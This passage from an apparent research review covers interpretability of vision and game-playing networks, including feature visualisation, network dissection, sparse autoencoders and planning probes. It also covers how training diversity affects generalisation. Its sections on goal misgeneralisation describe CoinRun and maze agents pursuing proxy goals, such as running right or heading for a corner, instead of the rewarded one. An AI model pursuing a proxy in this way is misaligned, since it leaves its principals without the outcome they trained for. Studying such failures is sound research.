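- They added noise to the images, both independently for each pixel and in correlated patches. They also briefly tried adversarial training, in which the training images include alterations designed to cause errors.

None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

Their explanation is that playing CoinRun doesn't require much vision. An agent can recognise a coin by a small configuration of pixels, and this shortcut works in the narrow range of images that the game produces. But the optimiser searches all possible images, and training did not constrain how the shortcut behaves outside the game's range. In one game image, ten combinations of position and feature made up more than 80% of the total attribution, as one would expect if the agent relied on a few small patches.

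Hilton and colleagues refined the diversity hypothesis in two ways after the failure. First, a lack of diversity at a low level of abstraction, such as in colours and textures, seems to make features harder to interpret at every level. They suggest this may be because the gradient has to pass back through the early layers before it reaches the image. If so, the refinement is about the method more than the features, since the same layer gave recognisable results when they used real game images.

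The second refinement is that diversity may need to be judged against what the task requires. Random artwork and added noise increased diversity below the level of objects, but an agent could still rely on simple visual cues. This plausibly explains why neither change produced the effect expected from the "if" half of the hypothesis. However, the refinement makes the hypothesis even harder to falsify, because a defender can now reply that the task didn't need the extra diversity. A fairer test would change the task as well, for example by scattering decoys that share the coin's colours but not its shape.

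The same problem can arise outside games. Suppose a unit in a photograph classifier adds together the outputs of a dog detector and a detector for some pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs. On photographs, the unit behaves exactly like a dog detector, but an image optimised to activate it may show the pixel pattern if that gives a higher activation. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) cites *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) as demonstrating that feature visualisations can mislead and are not guaranteed to be reliable. A clear picture of a dog is therefore some evidence for a dog detector, but it needs checking against real images.

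### Using real images instead

The alternative is to collect the real images that activate a unit most. Hilton and colleagues used this method to label 16 directions in the agent's third layer, with labels such as "coin", "step", "long left-facing wall" and "top left corner of box". Several labels joined two things with "or", such as "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one ended in a question mark.

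Real images show how a unit behaves on the kind of input it will receive, and researchers can look at weak responses as well as strong ones. But real images do not separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. If every photograph of grass in the collection also contains a cow, the top images for a grass detector will look just like those for a cow detector. Optimisation could in principle distinguish the two detectors by producing an image of grass without a cow. *Feature Visualization* places the two methods on a scale, with unconstrained optimisation at one end, real images at the other and regularised optimisation in between.

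### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used real images to compare two networks of the same design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as offices, restaurants and streets.

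For each unit, crowd workers saw the 60 images it responded to most strongly, cropped to the relevant regions. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture or material, a surface, an object part, a whole object or a scene. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. In the later layers, the scene network had more units that responded to objects than the object network did, although none of its training labels named an object. The object network had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts.

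The scene network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings and nine for people at different scales or doing different things. It also had six for lamps, each for a particular type of lamp. The object network had 15 units for dogs, which fits the abundance of animals in ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how loosely the parts of an image are arranged. The parts of a face keep nearly the same relative positions, so many arbitrary groupings of them would identify a face equally well, and those groupings need not match the parts people have words for. A bed, a lamp and a cabinet can stand almost anywhere in a bedroom, so it helps to detect each one separately. Similarly, the readable features in CoinRun detected objects whose positions the level generator randomised. This is good support for the diversity hypothesis at the level of objects, from a very different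 kind of task.

The study also tested why some objects get detectors and others do not. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it is the best single clue. Walls, for instance, are common but do little to distinguish a bedroom from other rooms. When the researchers removed as much as they could from bedroom photographs without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the wall in 28%. So the objects that get detectors are mostly the ones that help with the task. Hilton and colleagues later added this qualification to the "if" half of their hypothesis.

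### Matching units to labelled concepts

Asking crowd workers about every unit is slow, and their labels are hard to compare across networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the process with a collection of images called Broden, in which people or programs had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts. The concepts range from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. The method treats each unit as an attempt to mark out a concept:

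1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region *M* where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare *M* with the region *L* that Broden labels with a concept, over all relevant images, by dividing the overlap by the total area that the two regions cover:

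IoU = Σ |*M ∩ L*| / Σ |*M ∪ L*|

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one of its units detects.

This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and the concept also covers 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77 divided by the 1,923 pixels they cover together is 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to judge the labels of units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, mainly because Broden's few colours and textures don't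 cover everything that early units respond to.

A more serious objection is that these units may not be "detectors". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, took units that network dissection had labelled as object detectors and tested how well each one could tell whether an image contained its object. In networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, the units missed many images that contained the object, responded to many that did not, or both. Unit 150, the aeroplane unit, did rather better. A label based on a unit's strongest responses may not describe its other responses, so it is safer to read the counts below as numbers of units whose strongest responses match a concept.

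### Places, ImageNet and training without labels

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report how many object detectors two network designs contain. AlexNet is an early design with five convolutional layers, and ResNet is a later one with many more.

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
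| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on Places produced features for more kinds of objects in both AlexNet and ResNet, though the advantage was much smaller in ResNet. The architecture mattered more than the training images, partly because ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256.

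Bau and colleagues tested two versions of Places, one with 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene and one with 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds. They report that the second version produced more unique detectors, so more kinds of scene went with more detectors even though there were fewer photographs. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation either, because ImageNet has 1,000 and produced fewer unique detectors than either version of Places.

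These comparisons favour the diversity hypothesis, where diversity means the variety of objects and arrangements within scenes. But ImageNet and Places differ in many other ways, and Broden may bias the result towards scene networks. Much of Broden comes from collections of densely labelled scenes, so it includes labels for the furniture and buildings that a scene network would need to recognise. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label scores nothing, even if a person would easily recognise what it responds to.

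*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examined 12 networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or colouring a grey photograph. They all scored well below networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels, and had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Their features again reflected what the task required. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour, while the sound network had some detectors for people and cars, which make noise. A network trained to caption photographs, by contrast, developed many object detectors.

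So a lack of object detectors can reflect an undemanding task as much as a lack of diverse images. But object detectors can form without human labels. In their later study, Bau and colleagues dissected a network that had learned to generate realistic pictures of kitchens from unlabelled photographs. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. Generating a convincing kitchen requires getting the oven and the chairs right, while colouring a picture of one may not. All the photographs showed a single kind of room, but kitchens vary a good deal in their contents and layout, and that variation seems to have been enough for object detectors to form.

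Retraining a network on different data for a different task can change the features it detects. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 117 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer switched to different concepts, while the rest kept theirs. A detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls, and two other dog detectors came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. The old and new concepts often shared a shape, texture or colour.

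Bau and colleagues also found that units that were important to many scene categories matched concepts better than units that were important to one or none. This supports the hypothesis's step from general to interpretable features within a single network, where the training data is the same for every unit.

### Same data, different counts

Several experiments changed the number of nameable units without changing the training images. In one, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation *Q* to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. If *f(x)* is the original layer and *g* is the rest of the network, the rotated layer is *r = Qf(x)*, and computing *g(Qᵀr)* gives exactly the same outputs as before. The number of unique detectors still fell by 80%.

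The two versions give the same answer for every image, so they generalise equally well, yet one has five times as many nameable concepts as the other. The general features still exist as directions in the rotated network, but they no longer line up with single units. The argument that diverse data produces general features, which people can then interpret, explains at most why such directions exist, not why training tends to line them up with units.

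Training details had smaller effects of the same kind. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5% against 50.0%). Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced many more unique detectors and left accuracy about the same. A further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. Comparisons of training data have to hold these choices fixed, as those between AlexNets did but those between newer networks often do not.

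### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that measures understanding without a list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The 18 reference images are either real photographs or constructed ones. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, this study and a follow-up found that constructed images help people predict a unit's response, but no more than real photographs do.

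Zimmermann and colleagues then ran the test on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 participants per unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million.

With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder to interpret. People did no better on networks that classified more accurately or whose decisions more closely resembled human ones. Real photographs helped people more than constructed images did for every network where the two could be compared. Constructed images from a ResNet trained to resist adversarial images were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary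 ResNet, but still much less helpful than photographs.

The comparison most relevant to the diversity hypothesis involves two pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair had the same design, but one was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, while the other was first trained on 400 million captioned web images using CLIP, which matches images with captions. The web images covered a far broader range of subjects, but the units in the networks trained on them were no easier to interpret on average.

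This is evidence against the idea that interpretability keeps rising with diversity. But the hypothesis requires only that the data be diverse enough, and ImageNet may already meet that requirement. The CoinRun scores also stopped rising between 30,000 and 100,000 levels. All nine networks had learned from at least a million varied photographs, and none was comparable to the agents trained on 100 levels, so the study does not test the "only if" half of the hypothesis.

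The "if" half has less support, because a score of 80% overstates how well people understand the units. The basic test uses the photographs that produce a unit's most extreme responses in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and performance dropped sharply. With constructed reference images, it fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests. So even in networks trained on hundreds of millions of images, people understand what a typical unit responds to most strongly but not much about its other responses.

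One pattern favours the hypothesis but is not visible in the averages. In the two CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than units in earlier layers. This difference was much smaller in networks of the same designs trained only on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may improve the later layers at the expense of the early ones. We would expect only the later layers to improve if web images add more variety in objects and subjects than in edges and textures. But the hypothesis does not explain why the early layers should get worse. The CLIP networks were also trained on a different task, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the images.

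The human test and network dissection also rank network designs differently. Dissection ranked ResNet well above GoogLeNet, but people found GoogLeNet's units at least as easy to predict. Dissection counts the concepts represented in one late layer, while the human test samples units from many layers and measures how predictable each one is. A network could easily gain concepts without its typical unit becoming any clearer.

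### Sparse autoencoders and newer vision networks

The human test looked at single units, and the rotation experiment shows that this can miss features. If broader data leads a network to represent more features than it has units, the features will overlap in superposition, and each unit will become harder to name even if every feature is clear. Much recent work therefore uses sparse autoencoders to separate the features, and researchers interpret the features the autoencoder finds instead of the units.

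*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in DINOv2, an image network trained without labels; in the image generator Stable Diffusion; and in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier only on photographs of aircraft. Several of the autoencoder's features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, while others mixed unrelated patterns. Like the kitchens, this would suggest that recognisable features can form without a broad range of subjects in the training data, but the inference is weak because classifiers of this type often start from weights trained on ImageNet, and the features could come from there.

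Comparing how well different networks' features can be explained requires a trustworthy score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts one from research on language models. A program divides each of the images that most activate a feature into a grid of 16 patches and captions each patch. A language model reads the captions for five of these images, along with the feature's activations, and proposes what the feature responds to. It then uses this explanation to predict the feature's activations for ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation has no predictive value.

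They applied this to DINOv2, to a vision transformer (ViT) and to SigLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. They trained three types of autoencoder on each network, using three image collections: birds, a 100-category subset of ImageNet and a mixed set of objects. Averaging their scores over the three collections gives:

| Type of autoencoder | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
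| Standard | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

SigLIP has the most interpretable features with the standard autoencoder and the least interpretable with matching pursuit. The networks' ranking depends on the tool, so the table can't show which network's training produced clearer features. The comparison across image collections can't show this either, because it varied the data for the autoencoders and left the networks' training unchanged.

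The scores are also uncertain. Chiaburu and colleagues found that their measure did not correlate strongly with any other common measure of autoencoder quality. A small study with 16 participants gave it some support, as its values for individual images correlated at 0.62 with the values people achieved on the same task. However, that correlation is based on only 14 images and two features, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A stronger test of diversity would be to train one network design on nested sets of photographs, from a few kinds of scene to hundreds, while keeping the task and the number of photographs fixed. People could then try to predict the responses of both the units and the autoencoder features, including the weaker responses where Zimmermann and colleagues saw understanding break down.

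## Which goals and skills game agents carry to new levels

To succeed in a level it has never seen, a game agent needs the skill to get around and the right goal to pursue. Experiments on generated games show that an agent can have one without the other. Training on thousands of levels usually produces the skill, but whether the agent pursues the right goal depends on how the levels vary.

### Training levels and unseen levels

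*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, the set of 16 generated games that Raileanu and Fergus used, to measure how well agents generalise. Each game's generator randomises the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. As in the CoinRun experiment, researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on the generator's full range. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training and test scores.

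Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their own levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The interpretability scores of CoinRun agents rose most steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, so interpretability seems to improve over roughly the same range as generalization. In many games, the agents' scores on their own training levels also improved once the set was large enough. With classifiers, larger training sets are usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mixture of levels acts as a curriculum, because what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

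A further experiment removed the random choice of level. The agent always started on the same level, reached each new level only by finishing the one before, and ended the episode if it failed. The sequence had no fixed end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores showed real progress. When they were tested on levels in random order, their scores collapsed. They had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The older Atari benchmark trains agents in roughly this way, so a high score there may partly reflect memorised sequences.

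Generalisation depends on network size as well as the number of training levels. With 500 training levels per game, networks with two or four times as many channels did better on unseen levels. Nobody checked whether the larger networks' features were also easier to interpret, which would have helped to separate the effect of generalisation on interpretability from that of diversity.

### Running past the coin

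Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so anything the generator never varies is the same in both. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

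Goal misgeneralisation is the name for this kind of failure. The agent keeps its skills out-of-distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it comes from a "device", a simple rule that maps each observation to an action. If *p*_agt(τ) and *p*_dev(τ) are the probabilities of the path under the two explanations, averaged over many possible rewards and many possible rules, a policy misgeneralises when its reward is low but

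*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ)

holds on average. They tried this on paths that a program had generated in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths leading straight to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as the work of an agent and 30 as the work of a device. Lower is better, so the first explanation won easily. Paths that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers relied on watching what the agents did.

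Success rates alone can be misleading here, because the moved coin often lies on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that chose randomly between running right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their ordinary agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

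Agents missed the coin far less often when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The agent's policy behaved as if the goal were to move right, while its value function gave the highest value to being next to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimated value of 950 game images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the character pass through the end wall, the value peaked just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases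 where it got that far.

Hilton and colleagues had found a coin detector in their own agent's value function, but when Langosco's group tested that agent on levels with moved coins, it ran past them too. On these levels, the attribution method no longer gave one clean coin feature, and some directions that responded to coins also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group considered this inconclusive, but it suggests that the label "coin" was accurate mainly for coins in their usual surroundings, which the generator had never varied.

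### Why 100,000 layouts were not enough

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end, and the reward cannot favour either. Adding levels with new arrangements of pits rules out memorised routes, which fail when the pits move, but it doesn't rule out going right, because both policies still earn the same reward.

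Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this argument into a definition. Let *V^R*(π; θ) be the expected reward of policy π on level θ under the true goal *R*, and let *R̃* be a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

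argmax_π *V^R̃*(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π *V^R*(π; θ)

Training on such a level can never count against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

Now suppose that a share α of the training levels do distinguish the two goals. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the proxy everywhere lowers the average reward by at most α. In practice, training stops at some policy whose average reward is within a margin ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy is within that margin, so training can end there. With 10 distinguishing levels in 100,000, for example, the reduction is at most 0.0001. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. The policy that results depends on what the network learns most easily, and running right is probably easier to learn than looking for a coin.

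Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games, using a program that generated a practically unlimited supply of new levels during training. In the first game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, which break these patterns, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and chest games, but only about 1% in the dish game. Since 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, there is probably no general threshold.

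The same generator can give better results if training uses the rare levels more often. A program can do this by selecting levels with high regret, which is the best reward any policy could get on a level minus what the current agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the program will keep choosing those levels. In the corner game, every regret-based method taught agents the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels. The most powerful method, which could also edit levels and calculate the best possible reward exactly, succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%.

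When that version had to estimate the best reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game, because agents rarely achieve a high score there by chance and the estimates were poor. Regret-based selection also needs a way to find or create distinguishing levels. When it has those levels, it pushes training towards policies that hold up under many shifts. A separate theorem implies that agents robust to a wide enough range of shifts must learn the causal structure of their task.

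### Cheese detectors in the maze agent

Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure in mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a corner region during training, and gradually enlarged the region to a size of 16. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, spreading the coins over a fifth of each level had worked much better.

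In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. Its position did not predict the reward, but its colour and shape always occurred together. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour colour over shape when both predict the answer.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the maze agents. It had trained on 100,000 mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not simply head for the corner.

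Three distances together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps along the path. The straight-line distance would not matter if the agent simply took the shortest route. The cheese seems to attract the agent more when it is close by on the screen, even behind a wall.

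Mini and colleagues then inspected a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activations tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by encoding the cheese's position, though they also carry some other information.

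The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored this steering by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to a target, averaged over all the squares in 13 by 13 mazes. Editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese scored higher than either, so the agent must have other ways of detecting it, much as the CoinRun agent had spare ways of detecting buzzsaws.

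A readable feature therefore does not guarantee the right goal. This agent could detect cheese almost anywhere, and the detectors influenced its moves, but it still passed up the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. The result also suggests that a readable feature can form with little diversity in where an object appears. During training the cheese only ever appeared in one corner, yet the channels tracked it across the whole maze.

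Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these agents, with corner regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. The two with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top right corner. Looking for the cheese channels in all 15 would be a good test of the diversity hypothesis, because the agents differ only in how much the cheese's position varied.

### Layouts, objects and recipes in Banyan

These experiments mostly varied one property of a game. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a game called Banyan in which they could vary three properties separately. The agent moves around a grid, picks up objects and makes new ones, either by transforming one object or by placing two next to each other. Its task is to produce a goal object. It can see the grid and knows the goal, but it has to learn the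 recipe. Each task has:

- a layout, which fixes the walls and where the objects start;
- a topology, which is the abstract shape of the recipe, such as "transform one object, then combine the result with another";
- an object assignment, which says which objects fill the places in that shape.

The rules for what each combination produces never change.

Agents trained on one distribution of tasks, *d*₁, and then continued training on another, *d*₂. If *S*_end is the success rate at the end of training on a distribution and *S*_start is the rate at the beginning, the transfer gap is

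Δᵢ = *S*_start(*d*ᵢ) − *S*_end(*d*ᵢ₋₁)

An agent that finishes *d*₁ with 90% success and starts *d*₂ with 60% has a gap of −0.3. A gap of zero means that its success rate doesn't drop when it moves from *d*₁ to *d*₂. The second distribution contained 10,000 new layouts or object assignments, or 256 new topologies.

More diversity in *d*₁ brought the gap closer to zero along all three axes and with both training algorithms. Adding topologies improved learning more than the other kinds of diversity did, and only topological diversity visibly helped agents retain or improve their performance on *d*₁ after training on *d*₂. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse the order of steps it learned for one recipe topology when the walls or objects change, but that a new topology needs a new order, so an agent that faces many topologies has to learn more about how recipes work in general.

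They also tried a version with continuous movement, in which the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, and varied only the object assignments. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 1,000, the gap shrank from about −0.95 to about −0.5, which still means a loss of about 50 percentage points of success when the tasks change. With one task, training on the second distribution lowered performance on the first by about 0.8. With 1,000 tasks, the change was about zero. In Banyan, varying the objects had no visible effect of this kind, so the special role of topology may not hold in every game.

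The benefits of diversity did not accumulate over a longer series of distributions. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten distributions in a row, each with *n* layouts and *n* topologies. With *n* = 16, success at the end of each stage rose from about 0.69 on the first distribution to 0.94 on the tenth. With *n* = 256, success hardly fell when the distribution changed, but then barely improved, going from 0.79 at the end of the third stage to 0.81 at the end of the tenth. Final success fell steadily as *n* increased beyond 16.

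One possible reason is that 256 layouts and 256 topologies give 65,536 combinations, compared with 256 for *n* = 16, so the agent gets far fewer attempts at each one unless training lasts much longer. But this does not explain why, at *n* = 256, success on the first distribution rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the series, although the agent never trained on it again.

Seth and colleagues conclude that the network keeps refining its knowledge of what the distributions share and learns less about what is specific to each new one. But if the distributions are equally hard, better shared knowledge should help with the tenth as much as with the first. They suggest that the earliest tasks may have a lasting influence on the network's features, but they didn't examine those features. The plateau persisted with larger networks, with a transformer and with each of three methods designed for continual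 learning, and it also appeared in a physics game called Kinetix. Most of the long runs used only three random seeds, but the same pattern in so many settings is unlikely to be chance.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes. The agent's network is recurrent, so it carries its activations forward from one step to the next.

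They fitted linear probes to predict the agent's future from its current activations. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square. It was over 90% accurate for moves as far as 50 steps ahead. To check whether the agent used this information, the researchers changed the activations *h* by the smallest amount that raised the probe's output *p · h* to a chosen level α:

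*h′ = h + p* max(0, α − *p · h*) / ‖*p*‖²

With *p* = (0, 2), *h* = (1, 3) and α = 30, the output starts at 6. The edit changes *h* to (1, 15), which raises the output to 30. If the probe has found part of the agent's plan, the agent should then push the box in the new direction.

The table compares four probes. The prediction score is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The best-case effect counts an edit as successful if the agent accepted any alternative that didn't obviously ruin the level.

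| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe gives good evidence of a plan that controls behaviour. The other probes could read information from the network, but editing that information rarely had the intended effect.

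Giving the agent extra steps to compute before moving made its plan longer and more accurate, and six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before pushing, and its plan changed 60% faster while circling than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compared several complete plans and chose the best, though they have low confidence in that negative result.

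Some of these skills carried over to much larger levels. The agent's final layers only accept a 10 by 10 grid, so the researchers replaced them with probes that read the moves directly from the earlier layers. The modified agent solved larger levels, including a 13 by 17 one, which suggests that the earlier layers had learned something fairly general about pushing boxes.

This result is compatible with the diversity hypothesis. Sokoban's rules are fixed, but each level needs a different sequence of pushes, so the training data is diverse in the plans it requires. CoinRun needs much less planning, and Hilton and colleagues found the later layers of their CoinRun agent hard to decipher. However, Taufeeque and colleagues did not train agents on fewer levels, so it is unclear how much the 900,000 levels contributed. They also probed for concepts they had chosen in advance, which is an easier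 test than asking people to name whatever they find.

People have also judged how a game agent groups whole situations. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) sorted moments of play from Procgen games into clusters and showed 15 people video clips from each cluster. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 on most questions about whether the clusters made sense. The agents were trained with an extra module that encouraged clear clusters, so agents trained without it might score lower.

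### Language models trained on many environments

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning too, where an environment can be a whole type of problem. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, each of which generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers with a program. Examples include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. They trained four models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training set-up, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments.

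All four models did better on the unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. Similarly, in CoinRun, an endless supply of new layouts would not have taught the agent to look for the coin. Zeng and colleagues used only one nested series of training environments, so part of the improvement could come from adding particular environments that happen to resemble the test problems. Repeating the experiment with several random series would have shown how much.

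These models solve self-contained problems, whereas agents that use software tools act over many steps. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds practice environments for such agents. It reports that performance improved when the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75, and improved by a smaller amount when it rose from 75 to 85. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

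The kind of training environment may matter as much as the number of environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), language-model agents trained on Sokoban generalised well even to SciWorld, a much more realistic setting. Across the domains studied, agents kept more of their ability in other environments when the training environment contained a lot of information and required long planning. The paper describes this evidence as indicative because it covers only a few domains.

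## What image networks carry over to new tasks

Most of the game agents were tested on new levels of a game they had trained on, but image networks are often moved to a different task. Researchers commonly train a network on a large collection such as ImageNet (called pre-training), then train it further on a smaller dataset for another task, such as identifying animals in wildlife photographs. If the network does better on the new task than one trained only on the smaller dataset, some of what it learned from the first collection transfers. Researchers can therefore change the first collection, keep the second task fixed, and measure the effect on the features without asking anybody to name them.

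### Two reasons why copied layers fail

Researchers can reuse a layer by freezing it, so that its weights stay the same and only later layers learn the new task, or by fine-tuning it, so that its weights keep changing. Freezing is the stricter test of whether its features carry over, because they have to work unchanged.

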